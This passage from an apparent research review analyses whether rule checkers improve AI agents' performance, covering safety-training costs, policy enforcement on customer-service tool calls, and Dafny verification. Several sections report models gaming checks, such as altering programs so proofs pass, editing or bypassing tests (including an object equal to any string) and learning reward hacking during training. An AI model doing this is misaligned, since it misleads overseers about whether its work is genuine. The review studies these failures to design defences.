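The safest model lost almost half its accuracy. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage.

Later methods reduced the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning tasks together. They removed the part of each safety update that would have lowered reasoning performance. Average performance on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports losses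 within 1% on most benchmarks and 2.67% at worst. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other.

A model can have a low tax on one measure and still do worse on another. On three tests of excessive caution, the model that Sun and colleagues trained refused 5% of harmless requests before safety training and 22% after it. Without extra training against such refusals, it refused 48%. They also count any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero, so their measure can't show that safety training improved reasoning.

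These results are weak evidence about rules enforced by an external checker. Safety training can damage unrelated abilities because it changes the parameters that those abilities depend on. A checker leaves the parameters alone and passes permitted outputs through unchanged, so a rule about refunds can't make the model worse at algebra. It can lower quality only on the runs where it intervenes, though checking also takes time. A rule learned in training needs no check at run time, but the model isn't guaranteed to follow it. After training on long reasoning, the model in the table still answered almost a third of the harmful questions harmfully. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can even leave an agent less safe than the model it started from.

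## The view that the gain comes from something else

The third view is that agents in constrained systems often score higher, but not because the system blocks forbidden outputs. Developers who add a hard constraint usually change other things too. They may start counting violations as failures, explain the rule to the agent more fully, or let it try again after each rejection. Any of these changes could raise the score even if the system blocked nothing.

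### Counting violations as failures

Let $R$ be raw completion and $B$ the share of all tasks that the agent completes while breaking a rule. Compliant success is then

$$S = R - B$$

so it can rise because $R$ rises or because $B$ falls. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100 requests before and after the shop installs a checker:

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed ($R$) | 60 | 60 |
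| Completed with a rule broken ($B$) | 10 | 0 |
| Compliant success ($S$) | 50 | 60 |

Compliant success rises by ten points, although the agent completes no more requests than before. In the requests that account for the rise, the agent may have previously opened the order before identifying the customer. Now the checker blocks that call, so the agent asks for an email address before opening the order. The shop has good reason to prefer this, but the agent hasn't become better at resolving requests.

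The agent has to recover from the blocks, because compliant success would have stayed at 50 if it had given up whenever it was blocked. But recovering may have taken only one extra question.

Reporting raw completion next to compliant success controls for this explanation. When He and colleagues gave an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash a monitor that blocks forbidden calls, compliant success on the airline tasks rose from 38% to 62%, while raw completion stayed at 62%.

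A reported gain in compliant success can be hard to interpret without the raw completion rate. Kamath and colleagues found that enforcement raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliant success from 71.8% to 75.2% and its conformance from 77.4% to 100%. If both figures cover the same runs, the unconstrained agent broke a rule in 22.6% of them. It may have completed the task in all, some or none of those, so its raw completion rate was between 71.8% and 94.4%. Under enforcement the rate was 75.2%, so it may have risen by up to 3.4 points or fallen by up to 19.2.

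Even raw completion can be misleading when the task is to obey the rule. In some τ²-bench conversations, the customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and the correct result is an unchanged reservation. If a checker blocks the cancellation, such a task can count as complete even if the agent does nothing else.

This probably explains much of the gain that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured on the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They gave GPT-4o mini four checks that examined each proposed change to the records before it went through. The share of runs that ended with the correct records rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same increase. Nearly all of the increase came from one check, which blocked cancellations of ineligible reservations. The checks therefore raised the overall completion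 rate, but finding out whether the agent also got better at requests it should carry out would require scoring those separately from requests it should refuse.

### Telling the agent the rule

A constrained agent can learn about a rule from its prompt or from feedback after breaking it, while the agent it is compared with may get neither. SEVerA's tool-use comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowing the rules from the effect of enforcing them, since only the constrained version's planner saw the policy specification. For the Dafny tasks, Banerjee and colleagues credit the gains to "making constraints visible to the planner and enforcing them at synthesis time", which also combines two possible causes.

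A two-by-two design separates them by testing every combination of telling and enforcing. With invented completion rates, the results could look like this:

| | Rule not enforced | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told the rule | 40% | 42% |
| Agent told the rule | 47% | 50% |

Telling the agent the rule adds seven points without any enforcement. Enforcing the rule adds two points if the agent hasn't been told it and three if it has. Researchers who ran only the first and last of the four versions would find a gain of ten points and might credit all of it to the constraint.

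Several studies have compared the two versions in the bottom row. Kamath, He, Reddy and their colleagues all gave the unconstrained agent the policy in ordinary language, so the 12.4-point gain that Reddy and colleagues measured can't come from advance knowledge of the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also kept the written policy in both versions. In its τ²-bench runs where the monitor denied an action, compliance improved and task success stayed about the same.

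An agent may break a rule that is stated in its prompt. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its prompt included a rule against doing so. Researchers therefore can't assume that stating a rule in the prompt has the same effect as enforcing it.

The bottom row still doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding, because a system that blocks an action usually also explains why. The checks in Reddy and colleagues' experiment returned a reason with each rejection. The system in *PolicyGuide* (2026) turns the company's policy into a graph of steps. When the agent tries to change a record too early, the system blocks the call and returns the missing step. Success on the telecom tasks rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Ordered workflows account for 54.0% of the requirements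 in the telecom policy, but less than 5% in the airline and retail policies. The large gain came in the domain where a message about the next step can help most, as we would expect if the information caused the gain. But blocking the early calls may also have contributed.

One control still blocks outputs that break the rule but turns off the feedback. When Banerjee and colleagues tried this on HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA's score fell from 97.0% to 88.8%. But even a bare rejection tells the agent that its last output was unacceptable, and after several rejections the agent may work out the rule. It is therefore difficult to build a system that enforces a rule without revealing it to the agent.

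In the opposite control, the checker reports the violation but lets the agent go ahead anyway. AgentLTL's block-and-warn gate is close to this, since it lets a call through if the agent repeats it. If agents that only receive warnings complete as many tasks as agents that are blocked, then the information was enough to improve performance, and enforcement adds only the guarantee that the constraint holds.

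### Giving the agent more attempts

A checker that rejects an output normally gives the model another chance. Soteria's planner, for example, gets up to eight retries. In the Dafny agent that Banerjee and colleagues print in full, the main loop runs up to five times and each guarded call can draw up to five samples, so the agent could call the model 25 times for one program. It usually needs far fewer calls, but it used an average of 5,019 tokens per program on HumanEvalDafny, compared with 1,499 for the bare model. The unconstrained version of SEVerA can retry too, but the published token counts don't include it, so they don't show whether the two versions had similar budgets.

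Extra attempts explain less of the gain in some tasks than in others. On grade-school word problems, SEVerA used only 13% more tokens than the bare model, so most of its gain there must come from something else, such as better prompts or training.

Retrying also requires a signal that the first attempt failed. A Dafny agent gets one from the verifier, whether or not a rule forbids it from changing the program, but a customer-service agent often gets none. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of the failures they observed, the records were wrong but no tool had returned an error. An operator could not have known which of those runs to repeat. In such cases, the checker makes useful retries possible, and giving the unconstrained agent more calls would be a poor substitute.

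The control for extra attempts is to give both versions the same budget of model calls. Researchers have done this most carefully in code generation, where a common technique is to show a model its failed program along with the test results and ask for a correction. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three small models up to eight retries on 378 short programming tasks. In one version, the model received only the original prompt again, which Verma calls blind resampling. In another, it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. A third version added the actual test output. These are the shares of tasks solved:

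| Model size (parameters) | No retry | Blind resampling | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but the model scores 6.1 points lower with it than with blind resampling. Verma writes, "The control determines the conclusion." Models that saw their failed program often copied their mistakes, producing a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The harm shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and the differences at 7 billion parameters were not statistically significant.

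*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested harder cases, using three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and 290 task-model pairs in which none of eight earlier attempts had passed the public tests. Each method then got four new attempts. Showing the model its failed code rescued 8 of the 290 cases, and adding generic advice as a placebo raised this to 11. Replacing the advice with facts from the failed tests raised it to 26, but blind resampling also rescued 26. Unlike in Verma's experiment, the content of the feedback seems to have helped, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed code. In a small separate sample, the facts did worse than the placebo.

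Stronger models seem to make better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested four newer models on five successive attempts with error messages and on five independent attempts. The attempts with error messages did as well or better for every model except the smallest, which had 8 billion parameters, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The independent attempts also used a more random sampling setting, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback either.

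All three studies concern failed tests, which belong to the soft objective, and a message about a broken rule may work differently. The feedback test on HumanEvalDafny is closer to the case of hard constraints. Both versions could draw up to five samples per guarded call, and both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than those in Verma's and İşcan's experiments. The 8.2-point difference suggests that feedback can improve results beyond what extra attempts alone achieve. Researchers still need to measure this for each model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, warns that resampling, format correction and extra computation all inflate the apparent benefit of feedback in simple comparisons of systems with and without it.

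### Can the feedback be separated from the rule?

Supporters of the first view can reply that precise feedback depends on a formal rule. A program can report which part of a guarded call's rule was broken only because it can evaluate each part. It can't check a written policy this way, and a second language model that reads the policy and judges the output may make mistakes.

For example, one rule in the system that Palumbo and colleagues built blocks an email if the recipient is outside the company, the agent has relied on untrusted input, and the message depends on sensitive data. When the rule blocks an email, the system has already established all three facts and could report them to the agent. Such detail may matter a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a code-repair method that predicts which lines are faulty, because a failed test alone is too coarse to show a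 model where to make the correction.

On this account, the same checker produces the block, the message and the extra attempt, so it makes little sense to ask which of them causes the gain. This describes many constrained systems fairly well. It also explains why a developer who wants better performance may benefit from writing a formal rule, even if a looser description would be enough to tell the agent the rule.

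But the reply changes the claim, because Banerjee and colleagues attribute the main benefit to pruning. If the benefit comes from the message, a checker that applies the same formal rule but only gives advice could provide it. An agent might ignore that advice, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the refund rule in its prompt, and then enforcement would matter for performance as well as safety. Comparing an advisory checker with a blocking one, with the same messages and call budget, would test this directly.

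The reply also doesn't address the measurement explanation. However precise the feedback is, if a score rises only because the agent completes the same number of tasks with fewer violations, the rise is evidence of better compliance, and its ability to complete tasks may not have changed.

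## Program verification: does blocking cheats produce more honest proofs?

Program verification is a good test of the three views because a cheat there is easy to recognize and has no value. An agent that alters a Dafny program has only proved something about a program nobody uses, whereas an agent that breaks a shop's policy may still give the customer what they asked for. In an honest proof, the agent adds only loop invariants and other annotations, and the original program verifies. Published results list honest proofs and altered programs separately, so we can tell whether a constraint only prevents cheating or also leads to more honest proofs.

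### How a cheat passes the verifier

The loop that a model altered in the DafnyPro example also rearranges an array. Without that part, it needs only five lines:

```
method Scan(a: int, n: int) returns (b: int)
  requires a <= n
  ensures n <= b <= n + 1
{
  b := a + 1;
  while b < n
  {
    b := b + 1;
  }
}
```

The method is correct, but Dafny can't verify it as it stands. Dafny can prove that `b` is at least `n` when the loop ends, but it needs an invariant to prove an upper limit on `b`. Adding `invariant b <= n + 1` is enough.

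Suppose a model guesses `invariant b <= n` instead and makes it true by changing the first line to `b := a`, as in the DafnyPro example. Dafny then accepts the method. But when `a` equals `n`, the altered method returns `n` and the original returns `n + 1`, so the proof doesn't apply to the original.

DafnyPro's checker catches this because it compares the two programs as syntax trees, whose branches are the parts of each statement. Once the annotations are gone, the first statements still differ:

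```
original          model's answer
assign            assign
  b                 b
  +                 a
    a
    1
```

A tree doesn't record spacing or line breaks, so the model can reformat the program freely, but it can't change a starting value.

Tools that work on the text alone are less reliable. DafnyBench used one to strip the annotations from its programs. In one case the tool deleted only part of an invariant that ran over several lines, leaving a fragment that Dafny couldn't compile. In DafnyPro, Banerjee and colleagues found compilation errors in 70 of the 782 programs. After they repaired all 70, one of the two models they tested verified about 28 more programs and the other about 31 more.

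Another way to prevent cheating is never to let the model rewrite the program. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the Dafny language's own website, describes a tool that uses a model only to generate candidate annotations, then tries them at different places in the program. If none works, the program stays as it was. The model cannot change `a + 1`, so there is no need to check afterwards whether it did. But Banerjee and colleagues note that it is hard to generate annotations separately when a program has several loops or nested loops, which is why most systems have the model generate the whole program again.

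DafnyPro's results don't show whether blocking cheats leads to more honest proofs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it verified 86% of DafnyBench, 16 percentage points more than the same model with only the verifier's error messages. The best score when Loughridge and colleagues introduced the benchmark was 68%, and Banerjee and colleagues believe cheating had inflated the earlier results. But they attribute about 10 points of their own gain to a list of general proof hints, 3 to deleting unnecessary invariants and 4 to the repaired programs, and give no separate figure for the checker that blocks cheats. In their published pseudocode, the system also discards a rejected program without adding it to the history the model sees, so the model gets no feedback on why its attempt failed.

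### SEVerA's results as counts

SEVerA allows a more direct comparison. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Banerjee and colleagues evolved one agent with the DafnyPro checker as a hard constraint and one without it. On HumanEvalDafny, the honest success rate was 73.7% for the bare model, 84.8% for the unconstrained agent and 97.0% for the constrained one. On DafnyBench, the rates were 68.7%, 79.2% and 89.1%. If altered programs also count, the unconstrained agent's rate rises to 88.9% on HumanEvalDafny and 84.8% on DafnyBench.

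These percentages fit test sets of 99 programs for HumanEvalDafny and 707 for DafnyBench. Removing the training programs from the published sizes leaves 105 and 710, but Banerjee and colleagues also excluded from testing three solved examples that appeared in the planner's prompt. Excluding them explains the whole difference on DafnyBench and half of it on HumanEvalDafny. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. "Altered" includes answers that Dafny could no longer parse.

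| Benchmark and agent | Honest proof | Altered, verified | Altered, not verified | Unaltered, not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEvalDafny (99)** | | | | |
| Bare model | 73 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Hand-written agent | 86 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| SEVerA without constraints | 84 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| SEVerA | 96 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **DafnyBench (707)** | | | | |
| Bare model | 486 | 17 | 56 | 148 |
| Hand-written agent | 577 | 17 | 41 | 72 |
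| SEVerA without constraints | 560 | 40 | 16 | 91 |
| SEVerA | 630 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

The unconstrained agent's total on DafnyBench, 84.8%, falls between 599 and 600 programs, so the counts of 40 and 16 could be 39 and 17.

The constrained agent found 12 more honest proofs than the unconstrained agent on HumanEvalDafny and 70 more on DafnyBench. Fisher's exact test gives the probability *p* that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two agents were equally good. The table also repeats the test under two scoring rules that are more generous to the unconstrained agent.

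| How the unconstrained agent is scored | HumanEvalDafny | DafnyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Honest proofs only | 84 against 96, *p* = 0.005 | 560 against 630, *p* < 0.000001 |
| Altered programs that verified also count | 88 against 96, *p* = 0.05 | 600 against 630, *p* = 0.02 |
| Every altered program counts | 89 against 96, *p* = 0.08 | 616 against 630, *p* = 0.3 |

The first row shows that the gain in honest proofs is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test programs. The score excludes cheats for both agents, so the constrained agent did prove 12 and 70 more of the original programs.

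The second row counts every verified program, whether or not the agent altered it. By that count, the constrained agent's lead shrinks from 12 programs to 8 on HumanEvalDafny and from 70 to 30 on DafnyBench. The difference, 4 programs on HumanEvalDafny and 40 on DafnyBench, appears only when cheats are excluded from the score. The constrained agent must have honestly proved at least 8 programs on HumanEvalDafny and 30 on DafnyBench that the unconstrained agent couldn't verify even by altering them.

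The checker also did more than delete cheats from the results, since deletion alone would have left the honest counts at 84 and 560. Replacing each altered program with the original would have helped a little. On DafnyBench, 29.3% of the originals verify without new annotations. At that rate, about 16 of the 56 altered answers would have become honest proofs, for a total of 576 rather than 630.

### Where the extra proofs could come from

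The third row gives the most that blocking altered answers could have achieved on its own. It assumes that a checker rejected every altered program the unconstrained agent returned, and that the agent then always found an honest proof. Under that assumption, the agent would have reached 89 and 616. The constrained agent's remaining lead, 7 and 14 programs, is small enough to be chance. The results are therefore consistent with nearly every blocked edit leading to an honest proof, but it is also possible that fewer did and that the rest of the gain came from better prompts or more useful retries.

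Results for individual programs would help decide between these accounts, but the published totals don't show which programs the new proofs were for. If most were for the 56 programs that the unconstrained agent had altered, that would favor the first account. If most were for the 91 that it had left unaltered but failed to verify, blocking its final answers couldn't have produced them. The constraint might still have helped with those by stopping a forbidden edit earlier in the run, before the agent built more attempts on it.

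Cheating could plausibly displace honest work because an agent that retries until Dafny accepts its program will stop at the first altered version that passes, even if it could have found an honest proof on the next try. A checker that rejects altered programs makes the agent keep trying. On DafnyBench, 40 of the unconstrained agent's 56 altered programs verified, compared with 17 of 73 for the bare model. But the hand-written agent also retried, and only 17 of its 58 altered programs verified, so retrying alone can't explain the unconstrained agent's higher rate.

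Many of the bare model's edits also seem to have failed as shortcuts, since more than three quarters of the programs it altered on DafnyBench did not verify. A rule against editing loses nothing in those cases, because the agent had no valid proof.

Evolution without the constraint doesn't seem to have made the agent better at producing honest proofs than the hand-written one. The unconstrained agent verified slightly more programs in total on both benchmarks but had fewer honest proofs, 84 against 86 on one and 560 against 577 on the other. These differences could easily be due to chance, but we would also expect them if an unconstrained search sometimes settles on an agent that alters programs.

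Fisher's test accounts for chance in the choice of test programs but not in the search that produced the agents. In another search, the planner could write a better or worse agent, and Banerjee and colleagues report only one score for each version in their results table. Several independent searches with and without the constraint would provide stronger evidence than a larger test set. Because the two agents attempted the same programs, a paired comparison would be more precise than Fisher's test, but it requires each agent's result on each program.

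The comparison also includes the effect of the violation feedback. When Banerjee and colleagues turned it off, SEVerA's lead over the unconstrained agent on HumanEvalDafny shrank from 12 honest proofs to about four. The evidence that the complete system finds more honest proofs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that forbidding edits causes the improvement.

### Hidden and read-only tests

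Most programmers use tests rather than proofs, and agents can cheat on tests in a similar way. An agent that can't fix a bug may edit the test that detects it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by making tests contradict the written task. For instance, a test might require a function to return 3 when the written task specifies 2. The agent is instructed to follow the written task, so it can pass the test only by cheating.

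They built two sets of 349 impossible tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and on 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. To measure honest ability, Zhong and colleagues ran the same agents on the original, solvable tasks. They then compared three levels of access to the tests:

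| Access to the tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can read and edit them | Frequent | High |
| Agent can read them only | Lower, but some cheats remain | About as high |
| Agent can't see them | Near zero | Lower |

Hiding the tests prevented cheating best, but it also removed information that an honest programmer can use to find bugs, since a test shows what the program should do in a particular case. Read-only tests keep this information and block only edits to the tests. In this experiment, performance stayed about the same when edits were blocked and got worse when the tests were hidden.

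The constraint in SEVerA raised the score, but read-only access didn't, possibly because there was little cheating to replace. On the original tasks, the models passed 80% of the time on average with a single submission, so they seldom needed a shortcut. The score with full access may also have included some cheats. Zhong and colleagues read runs on the original tasks that a monitoring model had flagged, and most of those they read were cheats. Honest success may therefore have risen slightly under read-only access while the overall score stayed level.

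Read-only access also stops only edits to the tests. These made up more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory tasks, so read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 had to return an error code that would match two different strings. It created an object that compared as equal to any string, which passed both tests without editing them.

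A stricter prompt sometimes worked as well as a restriction. On a set of short programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report a faulty test reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, with no statistically significant change in its performance on the original problems. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent abandon the task and ask for human help then lowered the rate to 9%, but slightly reduced performance on the original tasks. This option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

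### Shortcuts during training

A shortcut can have a much larger effect when a model is still learning. In reinforcement learning, every successful cheat earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A model earned most of its reward by passing all the tests for a problem. In one version of the training, it could also rewrite the function that ran the tests.

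After training, Wu and Tang removed this access and measured how many problems each model could solve. HumanEval and MBPP are two other sets of short programming problems.

| Model | Could edit tests in training? | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
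| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

Honest success was higher on all three benchmarks when the models couldn't edit the tests. Neither model could cheat in the final measurement, so the gain can't come from how the researchers counted violations. This is strong evidence that blocking a shortcut can improve performance.

Early in training, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 training steps, they returned to cheating, this time replacing the tests with lines that only printed a message. This earned the full reward, and by the end of training Phi-4-mini was cheating on 99.9% of the problems when it had access.

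The models turned to cheating because honest solutions brought them too little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly even though it could still edit the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, went back to cheating. When they limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models started cheating sooner. A restriction should therefore matter most on tasks that are hard for the model but that it sometimes solves honestly. If honest attempts never succeed, blocking the shortcut leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

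The experiment also compared a hard constraint with a soft objective. Wu and Tang left the tests open to editing but reduced the reward when another language model judged the solution a cheat. Phi-4-mini then solved 8.1% of the LeetCode problems. With a penalty based on the model's internal activity, it solved 12.0%. Both results were better than with no penalty, but worse than the 15.2% solved by the model that couldn't edit the tests. The order was the same for Llama-3.2-3B.

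Not every model discovers a shortcut, however. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. Of eight models trained directly on this task, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzle even though cheating would have earned the same reward, so a restriction would have had little cheating to prevent in them.

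This changed when Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats. Several previously honest models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually did so on 96.3% of the puzzles. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they had been able to find before. Cheating had replaced a skill, so preventing it can improve honest performance as well as reduce violations.

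The two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, so making the test file read-only would have stopped it. Qwen2.5-3B instead changed the target number in the puzzle to one it could reach, which a read-only test file would not have prevented.

Larger systems have more of these loopholes. In *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents in training recovered the correct fix from the project's record of past changes or copied a working version from another folder. The researchers removed those files and restored the original tests before scoring. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes an agent that found the hidden tests and the official solution on a public website. Hiding tests therefore works only if the agent can't find them elsewhere. Cheating is easier to block in Dafny, because the checker compares the entire program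 and rejects any change to the code, however the model came up with it.

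## Tool use: more tasks done, or only more tasks done within the rules?

Enforcing rules on tool calls usually helps agents complete more tasks within the rules. Researchers who also measured total completion, whether or not the agent followed the rules, found gains in some settings and losses in others. The largest gain came from a system that gave the agent a plan as well as a checker.

### From a written policy to a check on the next call

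The shop in τ-bench, the benchmark that τ²-bench extends, has a policy that tells the agent to confirm who the customer is before doing anything else. Kamath and colleagues wrote this policy as formal rules for Agent-C, a system that checks tool calls before they run. In simplified notation, their rule for opening an order is:

```
before   open_order(order)
require  an earlier call  user = find_user(email)
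where    owner(order) == user
```

Agent-C translates the rule into a formula about the list of tool calls in a run:

$$\forall t:\quad a_t = \text{open}(o)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, t' < t:\quad a_{t'} = \text{find}(e)\ \wedge\ r_{t'} = \text{owner}(o)$$

Here $a_t$ is the tool call at step $t$, $r_t$ is its result, $o$ is an order and $e$ is any email address. Whenever the agent opens an order, an earlier call must have found the customer who owns it. A failed search doesn't count, because it returns an error message instead of the owner's ID.

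Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database through small read-only functions that the developer supplies, so a rule can depend on facts that the agent has never looked up.

In one test conversation, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives the order number. Suppose the agent tries to open the order immediately. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the list of past calls and uses an automatic solver to check whether the run could still continue without breaking any rule. It can't, because the agent had to look up the customer first, and no later call can fix that. Agent-C discards the call before it reaches the database, and the model has to propose something else. If the agent then asks for an email address and finds the matching customer, the same call passes.

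Agent-C handles a rule about future calls differently. If the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file, since a later call can still close it, and checks the rule again when the agent tries to finish. If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C eventually substitutes a harmless call that records an error. The model can read that error on its next turn.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, also check proposed calls with a solver. AgentSpec, an earlier system, has simpler rules, each with a tool that triggers the check, a condition, and a response such as rejecting the call. Kamath and colleagues point out that these rules can't refer to the contents of the database. In their tests, AgentSpec failed to enforce the airline's limits on cancellations.

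### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues ran five models on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, three times each. Three are Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The columns on broken rules describe the agents without enforcement, and no run with Agent-C broke a rule.

| Model | Retail: runs with a rule broken | Retail: compliant success, without → with Agent-C | Airline: runs with a rule broken | Airline: compliant success, without → with Agent-C |
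|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 65.3% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6% | 17.5% → 52.8% | 69.3% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.3% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 64.7% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 28.7% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 30.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

Compliant success rose for every model on both sets of tasks, but the published results give only bounds on raw completion. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B completed between 25.5% and 87.8% of the retail tasks, depending on how many of its rule-breaking runs succeeded. With Agent-C it completed 53.3%, so enforcement could have either raised or lowered its raw completion. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the range without enforcement is narrower, from 76.5% to 83.5%, so enforcement raised its raw completion by at most 3.9 points or lowered it by at most 3.0.

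The true figure for Qwen3-32B was probably well above the minimum, since an agent that opens an order too early can still process the return correctly. Kamath and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for recording the customer's approval, so an agent that asked for approval but never called the tool may have broken the formal rule while following the written policy.

There is also a limit on how much blocking can achieve. A checker that only blocks forbidden calls has no effect on a run that contains none. If $V$ is the share of unconstrained runs that break a rule, then, apart from random variation between runs,

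$$S_{\text{with}} \le S_{\text{without}} + V$$

where $S$ is compliant success. On the retail tasks, blocking could have added at most 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gain was 3.9. The limit is less strict for the Qwen models, because Agent-C also forced their tool calls into the correct format, which could have helped in runs that broke no rule.

AgentSpec also raised the compliant success of all three Qwen models, though usually by less than Agent-C did. The exception was Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, where AgentSpec reached 38.7% and Agent-C 35.8%, even though AgentSpec let violations through in about a fifth of the runs. The difference is between one and two tasks out of 50, so it's weak evidence that looser enforcement works better. But Agent-C's stricter enforcement didn't produce more compliant successes here either.

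An unreliable checker can reduce the number of tasks that agents complete within the rules. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against the written policy. On the retail tasks, it raised Qwen3-32B's conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but lowered its compliant success from 25.5% to 9.6%. The two smaller Qwen models also had fewer compliant successes with DynaGuard than with no checker, presumably because it rejected calls that the agents needed to make.

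### SEVerA's four extra tasks

For tool use, the rule that SEVerA's agents must satisfy is that every call passes the Agent-C checker. Banerjee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B in all versions and tested them on 97 retail and 38 airline tasks from τ²-bench. SEVerA's pass rate was 53.6% on the retail tasks, against 49.4% without constraints. On the airline tasks it was 52.6% against 44.7%. Converted into tasks, the results are:

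| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: rule broken | Airline: passed | Airline: rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 11 | 74 | 5 | 26 |
| Agent-C | 41 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| SEVerA without constraints | 48 | 10 | 17 | about 10 |
| SEVerA | 52 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The constrained agent passed four more retail tasks and three more airline tasks than the unconstrained one. If the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three in each domain (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.67 for retail and 0.65 for airline). Pooling both domains gives *p* = 0.47. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the constraints raised the pass rate, and the data are also consistent with a small decrease.

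Most of the improvement over the bare model came without constraints. SEVerA passed 41 more retail tasks than the bare model, and the unconstrained version passed 37 more. The unconstrained version also broke far fewer rules than the bare model, although its planner never saw the policy specification. Apparently, an agent program that organizes the work well can prevent many violations even without constraints.

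It's also unclear whether "passed" counts every completed task or only those completed without breaking a rule. Banerjee and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of conversations in which the agent resolves the request, which suggests it counts every completed task. But their unconstrained agent passed 11.3% of retail tasks and broke rules in 76.3%. For the same model, Kamath and colleagues reported nearly the same figures, 11.3% and 76.5%, and they counted only successes that broke no rules. If Banerjee and colleagues also excluded violations, the unconstrained agent may have completed up to 58 retail tasks, six more than the constrained one.

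Banerjee and colleagues also compare SEVerA with Agent-C running on a much stronger model. SEVerA with Qwen3-8B passed 52.6% of the airline tasks, and they give 47.3% for Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, citing Kamath and colleagues. The December 2025 version of the cited paper gives 43.5%, measured on all 50 airline tasks of the older τ-bench. Since 47.3% corresponds to 18 of 38 tasks, Banerjee and colleagues may have recalculated the score for their own test tasks, which would make SEVerA's lead two tasks. Either way, the comparison can't show that constraints let a small model outperform a large one, because the benchmark versions differ and SEVerA had ten training conversations to learn from.

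### Soteria adds a plan

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, makes the agent write a plan before it acts. The plan is a flowchart whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on the results. For a request to cancel a flight, a first draft might look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked it, and cancel if it was 24 hours or less. The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and this draft omits that step.

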